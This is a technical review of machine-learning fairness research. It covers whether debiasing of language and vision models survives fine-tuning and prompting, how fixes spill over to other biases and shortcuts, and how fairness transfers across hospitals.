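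All eight models had already received training meant to align them with human values, but the study didn't test them before and after debiasing. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers, it mostly failed to detect the bias, which is a reason to doubt the prompting method that relies on a model to find and correct its own bias. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites work by Zhao and colleagues indicating that methods aimed at explicit bias may leave implicit associations unchanged.

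### When the right answer treats groups differently

BBQ rewards models for not distinguishing between people in ambiguous situations. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research has taken this idea too far, because distinguishing between groups is sometimes correct. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, and a shop that bans hats may still have to allow a hijab. Of the 37 fairness tests for language models they reviewed, 32 would give a perfect score to a model that never distinguished between groups.

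They built eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In half of each set, the correct answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model gets right:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{n_{\text{correct group}}}{n_{\text{correct group}} + n_{\text{wrong group}} + n_{\text{no difference}}}$$

Random guessing scores one third, and always answering "no difference" scores zero. A second measure tests whether a model distinguishes between groups only when it should, so a model that finds differences everywhere can't score well.

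Four of the sets test knowledge of facts, such as the law or the religious makeup of countries. The other four depend on value judgments, including whether a stereotype makes an insult more harmful and whether to increase a group's representation in an occupation. Someone who rejects those values could reasonably dismiss a low score on those sets, but a wrong answer about what the law allows is harder to dismiss.

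Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that greater capability wasn't enough to produce difference awareness, the ability to recognize when differences between groups matter, and that debiasing could reduce it. Prompts like those of Ganguli and colleagues could lead a model to deny a real difference even when doing so made its answer factually wrong. Larger models may be especially prone to this if they follow a request to be unbiased more closely. Testing that would require giving the same prompt to several sizes of one model, with some questions where group differences matter and some where they don't.

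## Whether debiasing before fine-tuning survives it

Few organizations can afford to pretrain a large model, but thousands may fine-tune or prompt the same one. If debiasing that model also made every model built on it fairer, the cost per application would be tiny, and downstream engineers wouldn't need group labels or fairness methods of their own. The evidence that debiasing carries over in this way is mixed. It generally seems more likely to last when the later task resembles the one it was designed for and the new training data doesn't reintroduce the bias. No study has properly tested whether debiasing lasts better in larger models.

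### Features that hide group membership

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) considers a data owner who sells information about people to companies without knowing how they plan to use it. The owner sells features computed by a trained network, the encoder, instead of raw records. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict each person's group from the features, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. A third network learns to reconstruct the original records from the features, which stops the encoder from discarding information that later tasks might need.

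For demographic parity, the adversary's score is

$$\Pr(\text{guess } 0 \mid A=0) + \Pr(\text{guess } 1 \mid A=1) - 1$$

Random guessing scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1. Any classifier built on the features can serve as an adversary by guessing group 0 for the people it accepts and group 1 for the people it rejects. If it accepts 62% of group 0 and 28% of group 1, it scores 0.62 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.34, which is its parity gap. So if the best possible adversary scores 0.05, no classifier built on these features can have a parity gap above 0.05, even if its developer wants to discriminate.

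This guarantee holds only if the encoder stays frozen, new people come from the same population, and the adversary is the best possible one. A real adversary is a network of limited size, so a later developer with a larger network might find group information that it missed. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the guarantee covers only the task of predicting that label.

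Madras and colleagues tested transfer to other labels on the insurance records of over 60,000 patients. They trained the encoder with a general index of illness as the label, froze it, and then trained ordinary classifiers on its features to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. Averaged over the ten tasks, the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates between patients above and below the age of 70 added up to 26 points for networks trained on the raw records and 16 for those trained on the adversarial features.

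Features from a network trained with a fairness penalty on its predictions did much worse, averaging 23 points. Features from a network trained without any penalty averaged 24. Training a network to make fair predictions on one task evidently doesn't ensure that its features will be fair when used for the next.

### Why no features are fair for every task

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that no useful set of features can guarantee fairness on all tasks. One reason is that populations change. If a classifier accepts some people in one group and rejects some in the other, its parity gap would be 100 points in a population made up of only those people. Lechner and colleagues give the example of features designed on data with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, which a bank branch then uses for 80 applicants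 from the first group and 37 from the second. (Different group sizes wouldn't break parity by themselves, because parity compares rates. The problem arises if the branch attracts different kinds of people within each group.)

Tasks can also conflict when the population stays the same. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay a loan, while half of each group would pass an exam, regardless of whether they would repay. If the features allow perfect predictions of both outcomes, someone could also use the loan prediction as an exam prediction. That classifier would predict a pass for 60% of the people who would pass in the first group and 30% in the second, which violates equalized odds by 30 points. Lechner and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable for any two different tasks on the same population, unless the groups have equal base rates on both.

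Their theorem covers every possible use of the features, including malicious ones. A developer who honestly predicted the exam results and got them all right would satisfy equalized odds automatically. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but upstream debiasing could still help most developers on most tasks. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives a more hopeful result, with approximate guarantees for several fairness measures on unknown tasks. These guarantees are exact only when the measures don't conflict.

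None of these guarantees applies once an engineer fine-tunes the whole network. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to show what might happen. Each training step can only add multiples of the training examples to the weights, as in Zhai and colleagues' analysis of reweighting. If a cue never appears in the fine-tuning data, its weight never changes, and any bias that depends on it remains. The same reasoning suggests that a fix would also remain, but that fine-tuning could undo it if the cue appears in the new data and helps predict the labels. Deep networks are more complicated, but the linear case is a useful guide to the experiments.

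### Hate speech, dialect and gender in RoBERTa

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) provide the main evidence that debiasing can transfer in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model similar to BERT, on one dataset with a debiasing method, then replaced its final classifier and fine-tuned the whole model on another dataset without debiasing.

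In the hate speech experiments, biased models tended to flag harmless sentences that mention groups, such as "I am a Muslim". The debiasing method penalized the model if removing a group word changed its prediction a lot. The table's bias score is based on how far the false-positive rate for each group word differs from the overall rate on 77,000 sentences made from templates. Lower scores are better. Gab is a social network, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

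| First dataset → second dataset | Second dataset only | Both, no debiasing | Both, first debiased | Second dataset only, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Debiasing in the first stage lowered the final score in all three cases. But when the two datasets differed, training on more hate speech data without debiasing produced about three quarters of the improvement. The remaining reductions of 1.4 and 1.8 points are no larger than the variation between runs. Debiasing the second stage worked much better, though on Gab it also lowered the model's F1 score for detecting hate speech from 49.6 to 43.4.

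Debiasing a model before fine-tuning worked better than debiasing it during fine-tuning in a test on tweets in African American English, which classifiers often wrongly flag as abusive. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model correctly passed 78.8% of these tweets. This rose to 81.2% when Jin and colleagues first used an adversary to debias the model on another Twitter dataset, but fell to 77.5% when they used the same method during fine-tuning instead.

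Reductions in gender bias were harder to transfer. Jin and colleagues debiased the model while training it to identify people's occupations from short biographies, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap in performance between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 9.3 points, smaller than the 10.5 points without debiasing but larger than the 8.0 points of a model not trained on the biographies.

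Freezing the debiased part of the model to preserve the fix usually made the results worse. In the dialect test, the share of tweets passed correctly fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and so relies more on simple cues.

### Debiasing word vectors before fine-tuning

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a much more negative conclusion with the same model. They fine-tuned it on two tasks, sorting over 400,000 online biographies into 28 occupations and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they debiased the model's word vectors, added random noise to them, or replaced the whole pretrained model with an untrained one.

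The debiasing method, SentDebias, removes gender from the word vectors, much as Bias Prompts removes it from CLIP's captions. It reduced the model's tendency to link occupations with "he" or "she". After fine-tuning, though, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly when the biography used "he". Even a model with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93, so the fine-tuning data alone was apparently enough to produce it.

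Steed and colleagues used a regression to compare the influence of the pretrained model's bias with that of the fine-tuning data. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's true-positive rate to men's. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by about as much as SentDebias had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. The pretrained model's bias mattered more for toxic comments than for biographies, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

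When Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation in the fine-tuning biographies, the pattern of bias hardly changed. They suggest that other words in the biographies still carried the same associations. They also deleted from the Wikipedia data every comment that mentioned a group. This removed the pattern of bias from an untrained model but not from the pretrained one, which classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Pretraining can evidently supply a bias when the fine-tuning data doesn't address it.

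*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) also found that a bias could persist after reweighting. The larger RoBERTa-large still showed strong evidence of bias on two of three tasks after fine-tuning on data reweighted to weaken misleading links between words and labels. Pretraining can't be the only reason, because networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were biased too. On the third task, only the networks trained from scratch showed strong evidence of bias.

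### Why the two RoBERTa studies disagree

Both teams used RoBERTa-base, so model size can't explain why one found transfer and the other didn't. The kind of debiasing probably matters more. Jin and colleagues changed how the model makes one kind of decision, then fine-tuned it on similar ones. Steed and colleagues removed a general association from the word vectors, then fine-tuned the model on biographies that contained the same association.

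The measured benefit also depends on the test. Jin and colleagues found their clearest improvements on separate collections of sentences about social groups. On posts from the second dataset, upstream debiasing lowered the bias score only from 46.4 to 42.7 for Gab and from 18.1 to 18.0 for Stormfront, though they consider these scores less reliable because they come from fewer examples. Steed and colleagues measured bias on the downstream task's own data, so the two papers' results differ less than their conclusions do.

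Steed and colleagues say their results tend to support Jin and colleagues' approach, because both studies show that fine-tuning can overwrite a pretrained model's biases. But if one round of fine-tuning can remove a bias from pretraining, a later round on biased data might bring it back.

### Planted and natural biases in vision models

Salman and colleagues tested whether a bias learned in pretraining survives fine-tuning. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset, and fine-tuned it on datasets without the square. When they added the square to test images, the network made more mistakes than one pretrained on clean images. The effect was large when they retrained only the last layer and smaller when they fine-tuned the whole network.

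They then tried to remove the bias by adding the square at random to images of every class in the fine-tuning data. This worked when they fine-tuned the whole network but not when they retrained only the last layer.

Biases that nobody planted also persisted through fine-tuning. Networks pretrained on ImageNet associate a chain-like pattern with fences. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with no fence category, and found that overlaying the pattern still pushed their predictions towards one class. The pattern did not do this to networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

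To test a social bias, they trained networks to tell young faces from old ones in CelebA. One pretraining set had 4,000 young women and 4,000 old men but only 1,000 each of young men and old women. The other had 2,500 of each group. They then fine-tuned both networks on 10,000 new faces, half young and half old. The network with the biased pretraining remained more sensitive to sex even when the new data had equal numbers of men and women in each age group, whether they fine-tuned the whole network or only its last layer.

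### How much new data overwrites a bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They pretrained one ResNet50 to classify sex in CelebA, as an extreme case of a biased model. They pretrained others to recognize hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all of each network's parameters on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes, and compared false-positive rates for women and men.

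The network pretrained on sex was more biased than the others on earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags, but not on seven other attributes. The difference tended to be larger when an attribute was more strongly linked to sex and harder to recognize than sex. It also depended on the amount of data, disappearing after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags.

Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias through the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned MoCo, a network pretrained without labels, on an eyebags task in which women made up only 20% of the people with eyebags. In the table, the first two rows after the baseline show results with newly chosen images, always 1,024 in total, and the last two show results from only reweighting the existing images. AUC again measures how well the network ranks the images.

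| Women's share of eyebags in fine-tuning | AUC | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test data | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30%, new images | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40%, new images | 0.85 | 5 points |
| 30%, reweighted | 0.886 | 34 points |
| 40%, reweighted | 0.86 | 17 points |

New images worked better than reweighting, but reweighting also removed much of the gap. Both fixes required few resources compared with changing the pretraining data. The choice of images also mattered when a network had rarely seen one version of an object. A network pretrained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from the Global North, identified 8.4% of household objects in a more geographically diverse collection. A network pretrained on more diverse images identified 13.1%. Raising the share of diverse images in the ImageNet network's 128 fine-tuning examples from 10% to 20%, or by about 13 photographs,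 increased its accuracy to 21.7%.

More fine-tuning data doesn't always reduce the effect of biased pretraining. On a version of COCO in which objects were strongly linked to sex, increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the difference between models with biased and unbiased pretraining. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the data was so skewed that the network benefited from keeping the bias.

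Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bias in the CelebA age experiment persisted after full fine-tuning. That experiment's network had learned the biased rule on the same age task, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's networks had to learn a new task after pretraining. The type of network may also matter. When Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow-square test with other networks, all of them seemed more resistant to the bias than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning.

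These vision experiments tested whether a bias lasts through fine-tuning. None of them debiased a network before fine-tuning it, but fine-tuning on biased images could plausibly overwrite a fix in the same way.

### Bias before and after prompting

Many users now adapt a language model just by prompting it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured bias before and after this adaptation in Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They used 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they compared how often the model linked the occupation to "he" and to "she", first when the model continued a text and then when it answered a multiple-choice question.

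The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 in every model. For questions about other groups, the correlation ranged from about 0.42 for nationality to 0.98 or more for age. This differs from Steed and colleagues' result, but it isn't very surprising, since the "before" and "after" models have identical parameters.

The amount of bias can also fall while the correlation stays high, because the differences can shrink while the occupations keep nearly the same order. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference between "he" and "she" sentences fell from 22.0 points to 9.9 when the model answered questions, and the correlation was 0.94. In the 8-billion-parameter version, 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, chosen to target the most biased occupations, lowered the average from 27.8 points to 15.1, and the correlation was still 0.91.

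In one comparison that did involve fine-tuning, Sivakumar and colleagues tested Mistral and Falcon before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. The correlations were 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, and average bias fell only from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. This could be because instruction data covers a wide range of requests and may do little to change associations between gender and occupation, whereas the models in Steed and colleagues' study learned such associations directly from biographies.

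### Prompts that reduce or reverse the bias

On Llama 3 8B, asking the model to avoid bias lowered the average only from 27.8 to 25.8 points. Asking it to explain or reconsider its answers raised the average to between 28 and 30. A method that first replaces gendered terms with neutral placeholders reduced it to 5.7, with some loss of accuracy. When Sivakumar and colleagues told the model the opposite of a stereotype, for example that all drummers are women, the average fell to 18.1 points, or to 9.3 if the prompt said "most" instead of "all".

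The next table shows how the two more effective approaches changed the correlation in each model. MMLU-Pro is a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | MMLU-Pro score | No debiasing | Neutral placeholders | "All" anti-stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.7% | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.6% | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.1% | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
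| Falcon 40B | 14.0% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better understanding and reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts. The last column fits this, but a correlation of −0.80 means that the bias largely changed direction, so the most capable model may just have followed the prompt most closely. With neutral placeholders, the correlation fell much further in Llama 3 8B than in the more capable 70B version. Falcon has five times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but responded much less to both methods, so ability may matter more than size. Four models are too few to establish either trend.

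The team concludes that developers should make pretrained models fairer before anyone prompts them. This is plausible, but they didn't debias a pretrained model and then test whether the improvement survived prompting.

### Fine-tuning on debiased text

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether less biased text produces fairer language models. Its software looks for imbalances between groups, filters out stereotypes, and adds copies of sentences with the group words exchanged, such as "she" for "he". This reduced both the imbalances and the stereotypes in the text, but models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters didn't consistently score better on bias tests after being fine-tuned on it.

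Görge and colleagues see this partly as a failure of the tests. The models may also have kept associations from pretraining, as the pretrained RoBERTa did when Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of a group. Görge and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on any text can change a model's bias score, so a fair comparison needs a second model fine-tuned on the original text, as in the hate speech experiments.

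### Testing transfer across model sizes

Most of these studies used one size of model. Wang and Russakovsky used only ResNet50 and left larger models to future work. Salman and colleagues compared several networks, but these differed in design as well as size. The two Llama 3 models in the prompting study differed in size, as did the models in Görge and colleagues' study, but neither team debiased a model before adapting it to a new task.

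A proper test would take several sizes of one model family, all pretrained on the same data, and make two copies of each. One copy would receive upstream debiasing, and the other would receive the same extra training without it. The researchers would then fine-tune both copies on the same task and use the same bias measure before and after. If $b$ is a model's bias, the share of the fix that survives is

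$$\frac{b_{\text{control, after}} - b_{\text{debiased, after}}}{b_{\text{control, before}} - b_{\text{debiased, before}}}$$

For example, debiasing a model before fine-tuning might lower its bias from 30 points to 10. If, after both are fine-tuned, the original model has a bias of 28 points and the debiased copy has a bias of 23, a quarter of the reduction has survived (5 of the 20 points).

The test would also need to vary the amount of fine-tuning data and how strongly that data supports the bias. Larger models might keep more of a fix because they often need less new training to learn a task. But they might also pick up a bias from fewer examples and so lose the fix sooner. Repeating the test with full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation and training of only the last layer would help separate the effect of model size from that of how much of the model changes.

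## Whether a fix for one bias carries over to other biases and datasets

A fix that survives fine-tuning may still work only on the bias and data it was designed for. Researchers have found cases where reducing gender bias in a language model left racial bias unchanged or made it worse. They have also found image classifiers that stopped relying on the background but relied more on another misleading cue, and models that treated groups equally at one hospital but not at another. There is some evidence that larger models lose less language ability when debiased, but very little evidence that fixes to larger models carry over better to other biases or datasets.

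### From one social attribute to another

Earlier results are mixed. Training on gender alone reduced several other biases in one of Xu and colleagues' tests, while a penalty for sex differences widened the gaps between age groups in Cherepanova and colleagues' X-ray networks. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran a broader test, applying four methods to ten language models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Each run targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and the team then measured bias in all four categories.

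Logit steering and activation patching both find a direction inside the model that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then remove it. Logit steering does this in the second-to-last layer, and activation patching does it in the last five. BiasEdit changes some of the model's weights to make stereotyped and anti-stereotyped text equally likely. The fourth method prompts the model to avoid the targeted bias.

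The test was StereoSet, which also gives an unrelated continuation for each sentence, such as one about dogs' tails after "My neighbor is Hispanic". The language score (LMS) is the percentage of items where the model finds at least one of the two relevant continuations likelier than the unrelated one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage where it prefers the stereotype, ideally 50. The main measure combines them:

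$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\ 100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

Debiasing significantly improved this score for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of the 160 runs. It significantly worsened the score for an untargeted bias in 31.5% of the 480 other comparisons.

A lower combined score doesn't necessarily mean more bias, though. A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 72. If debiasing lowers the first two scores to 80 and 56, the model is less biased but its combined score falls to 70.4. Some of the damage was probably general, because targeting profession and targeting race each lowered the profession score by an average of 3.2 points.

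Many of the runs also failed to reduce the bias they targeted, so they can't show whether a successful fix carries over. Logit steering reduced the targeted stereotype score in 35% of runs, activation patching in 42.5%, prompting in 45% and BiasEdit in 72.5%. Still, Chand and colleagues found many runs in which the targeted score fell and an untargeted one rose. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations, but the test has only 78 religion items, so four changed answers move the score by 5 points.

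Smaller models generally lost more of their language score. Chand and colleagues suggest that small models store concepts more compactly and intertwine them more, so any change disturbs more of them. The methods may also disrupt small models more. Activation patching always changed five layers, nearly a third of the 16 in Llama 3.2 1B but less than a sixth of the 32 in Llama 2 7B. A model can also keep its language ability without becoming less biased. On average, DeepSeek 7B, one of the largest models tested, preferred stereotypes more after debiasing, as did Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 3B.

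### A general procedure instead of a targeted fix

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, report a more hopeful result. They adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice, such as imagining a person who contradicts the stereotype. They taught these to language models by fine-tuning, by putting instructions or worked examples in the prompt, or by asking the model to revise its first answer. When the training examples covered only gender, bias on other dimensions fell by up to 14.8%.

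The paper also gives this figure as 14.8 percentage points, which would be a much larger effect. A 14.8% reduction would lower a bias score of 10 points only to about 8.5. The chart of these results for Llama-3.1 8B shows percentages relative to the untreated model, so the figure is more likely a 14.8% reduction.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from training on gender. The next table is from the main tests, where the training data covered nine kinds of bias. CrowS-Pairs measures how far a model's preference for stereotyped sentences is from 50%. WinoBias measures the difference in a model's performance between pronoun questions that fit occupational stereotypes and those that contradict them. The ideal score on both is zero.

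| | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, untreated | 15.2 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs, fine-tuned | 14.2 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, revised answers | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| WinoBias, untreated | 27.7 | 7.7 | 14.4 |
| WinoBias, fine-tuned | 26.1 | 6.6 | 15.2 |
| WinoBias, revised answers | 12.0 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

Fine-tuning alone did very little, while revision removed most of the measured bias. The revision prompt is an instruction to look for stereotypes about any group, so if it reduces religious bias, that isn't really a gender fix carrying over. This hardly matters to someone who wants a less biased model, and a general instruction may well be a better choice than a separate fix for each attribute.

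Revision didn't remove steadily more bias as models grew. The 70-billion-parameter model improved most on CrowS-Pairs, and the 8-billion-parameter model, which started out most biased, improved most on WinoBias.

The benefit also depended on the kind of text. When Llama-3.1 8B completed sentences about how other people regarded someone, revision lowered the share of negative completions from 20.9% to 13.1%. In sentences about occupations, revision raised that share from 0.5% to 7.5%. In another test, with 50 completions per method, fine-tuning plus revision cut the average harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 out of 6, mostly because the model refused or deflected. Its refusal score rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2.

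The two studies differ in too many ways to show that larger models have less spillover. Seven of Chand and colleagues' ten models had not been trained to follow instructions, which probably made the prompts less effective. All three of Raj and colleagues' models had been, and they were also larger and received more general instructions. A better test would apply the same gender-only fix to several sizes of one model family and measure the other biases before and after.

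### From one shortcut to another

Images can contain several misleading cues, or shortcuts, at once. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens when an engineer corrects only one shortcut. In the training set, the background and the object beside the car each match the type of car 95% of the time. The two cues are independent, so both fail to match it in only 0.25% of images. Sarridis and colleagues later compared vision-language models on the same dataset.

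The team trained ResNet-50 networks with labels for just one of the cues. The table shows how many points of accuracy each network lost when one cue was misleading, compared with its accuracy on the usual mix of images. A negative number means the network did better when the cue was misleading.

| Method | Background labeled: misleading background | Background labeled: misleading object | Object labeled: misleading background | Object labeled: misleading object |
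|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.6 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Subsampling | −1.3 | 36.4 | 60.2 | −2.5 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 9.8 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 8.6 |

Every method reduced reliance on the labeled cue and increased reliance on the other cue. Subsampling reduced reliance on the labeled cue the most, but in one case it made the other cue almost four times as harmful. Deep feature reweighting had the smallest effect on both cues.

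Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a simple linear model. Suppose each cue has a strength $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is how often it matches the label in training. When the main feature points to the right answer, the classifier is correct if

$$s_{\text{main}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0$$

Training on images in which a cue appears at random removes that cue from the sum the classifier uses to choose a label. Suppose the background and the object each match the label 95% of the time, which gives each a strength (in log-odds) of about 2.9, and the main feature matches it 90% of the time, for a strength of 2.2. When only the object is misleading, the total is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, so the classifier is right. Removing the background cue lowers the total to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the classifier is wrong because the background no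 longer cancels out the object's influence.

When both cues are misleading, the total rises from −3.7 to −0.7, so the classifier is still wrong but a smaller change would correct it. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy for individual groups. This fits Li and colleagues' results, in which group DRO with background labels reduced the loss on images with two misleading cues from 68.5 points to 56.5.

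Alavi also tested the theory on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Removing the background cue from a pretrained ResNet-50 lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% without the background cue, 85.8% without the watermark cue, and 98.2% without either. A CLIP model's results changed in the same directions on average. The harm was much greater in a network trained from scratch on images of cats and dogs with eight shortcuts. Removing four of them cut accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four could mislead.

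An engineer who knows every shortcut can avoid this problem. With labels for both cues in UrbanCars, group DRO reduced both losses, although accuracy on the usual mix of images fell from 97.6% to 91.6%. Methods that infer the labels are less reliable, because a network learns different shortcuts at different times. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that an early version of the network got wrong. The method reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object when that early version was trained for one pass through the data, but did the opposite when it was trained for two.

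*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that tests for known shortcuts can't show whether a model has switched to an unknown one. It also says it is unclear how best to remove shortcuts from models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned.

### Do larger pretrained models avoid the problem?

Li and colleagues also studied naturally occurring shortcuts. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learn to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to test images lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 percentage points. Larger vision transformers with more pretraining lost far less accuracy, but none was completely unaffected.

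The next table compares two sizes of vision transformer. The SWAG models were pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. Each figure is the number of accuracy points a model lost when the researchers added a watermark, changed the texture or replaced the background with one from a random category.

| Model | Watermark | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet only | 6.7 | 62.6 | 5.4 |
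| ViT-B, SWAG, linear probe | 7.8 | 67.3 | 10.4 |
| ViT-B, SWAG, fine-tuned | 5.4 | 67.0 | 4.4 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet only | 6.1 | 61.4 | 6.5 |
| ViT-L, SWAG, linear probe | 5.7 | 60.3 | 7.3 |
| ViT-L, SWAG, fine-tuned | 3.2 | 63.5 | 2.9 |
| ViT-L, CLIP, no fine-tuning | 4.5 | 61.3 | 3.7 |

With a linear probe, SWAG pretraining nearly doubled the smaller model's reliance on backgrounds but only slightly increased the larger model's. After full fine-tuning, both relied on backgrounds less than the ImageNet-only models did. CLIP was no worse than the ImageNet-only ViT-L on any of the three cues, though it barely differed on texture.

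Li and colleagues conclude that many large pretrained models reduce some shortcuts and amplify others. For texture, whether a model appears to amplify the shortcut depends partly on the measure. The fine-tuned SWAG ViT-L fell from 88.1% accuracy to 24.6% on the altered images, while the ImageNet-only version fell from 79.7% to 18.2%. The fine-tuned model lost more points but was still more accurate on the altered images.

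The same paper tests a dedicated debiasing method, Last Layer Ensemble, on two model sizes. The method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. Both models, a ViT-B and the larger ViT-L, were pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. The method reduced the watermark loss by 2.1 points in the ViT-B and 2.6 in the ViT-L, the texture loss by 6.4 and 6.2, and the background loss by about 0.8 in both. Neither model lost much more than a tenth of a point of ordinary accuracy.

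So the fix worked about equally well in a model with over three times as many parameters, and it didn't make any of these shortcuts worse. But it requires a list of the shortcuts in advance, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### From one hospital to another

A fix can also fail when the task and social groups stay the same but the data comes from another source. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models to detect four findings on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training or one of five other methods. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap on new Boston images without much change in overall performance.

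The team then tested the models on X-rays from other sources. Models that performed better overall in Boston also did so elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five of 16 combinations of finding and social attribute, and weakly positive in three. It was 0.98 for fairness across age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs. For fairness across combined sex and race groups in detecting collapsed lungs, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

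Models whose features contained less information about patients' age, race or sex were often the fairest on the outside data. This favors methods that hide group membership, like the adversarial encoder Madras and colleagues developed.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out when fairness should carry over. If $X$ is the model's input and $S$ is the place the data comes from, a demographic parity gap stays the same when

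$$P(X \mid A, S) = P(X \mid A)$$

In words, each group's inputs must have the same distribution in both places. For equalized odds, this must hold within each combination of group and true label:

$$P(X \mid A, Y, S) = P(X \mid A, Y)$$

Setting a separate cut-off for each group can fail, as an invented example shows. A classifier gives each person a high, medium or low score. In both groups, 60% of people whose true label is positive score high and 20% score medium, while 10% of people whose true label is negative score high and 20% score medium. To reach parity in the first town, an engineer accepts only high scores in group 0 but both high and medium scores in group 1.

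| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First town, truly positive | 60% | 20% |
| First town, predicted positive | 40% | 40% |
| Second town, truly positive | 40% | 40% |
| Second town, predicted positive | 30% | 50% |

The same cut-offs produce a 20-point gap in the second town. The correction created this gap, which would not exist if the engineer had accepted only high scores in both groups. The equalized-odds gaps are 20 points in both towns because the scores of true positives and true negatives haven't changed.

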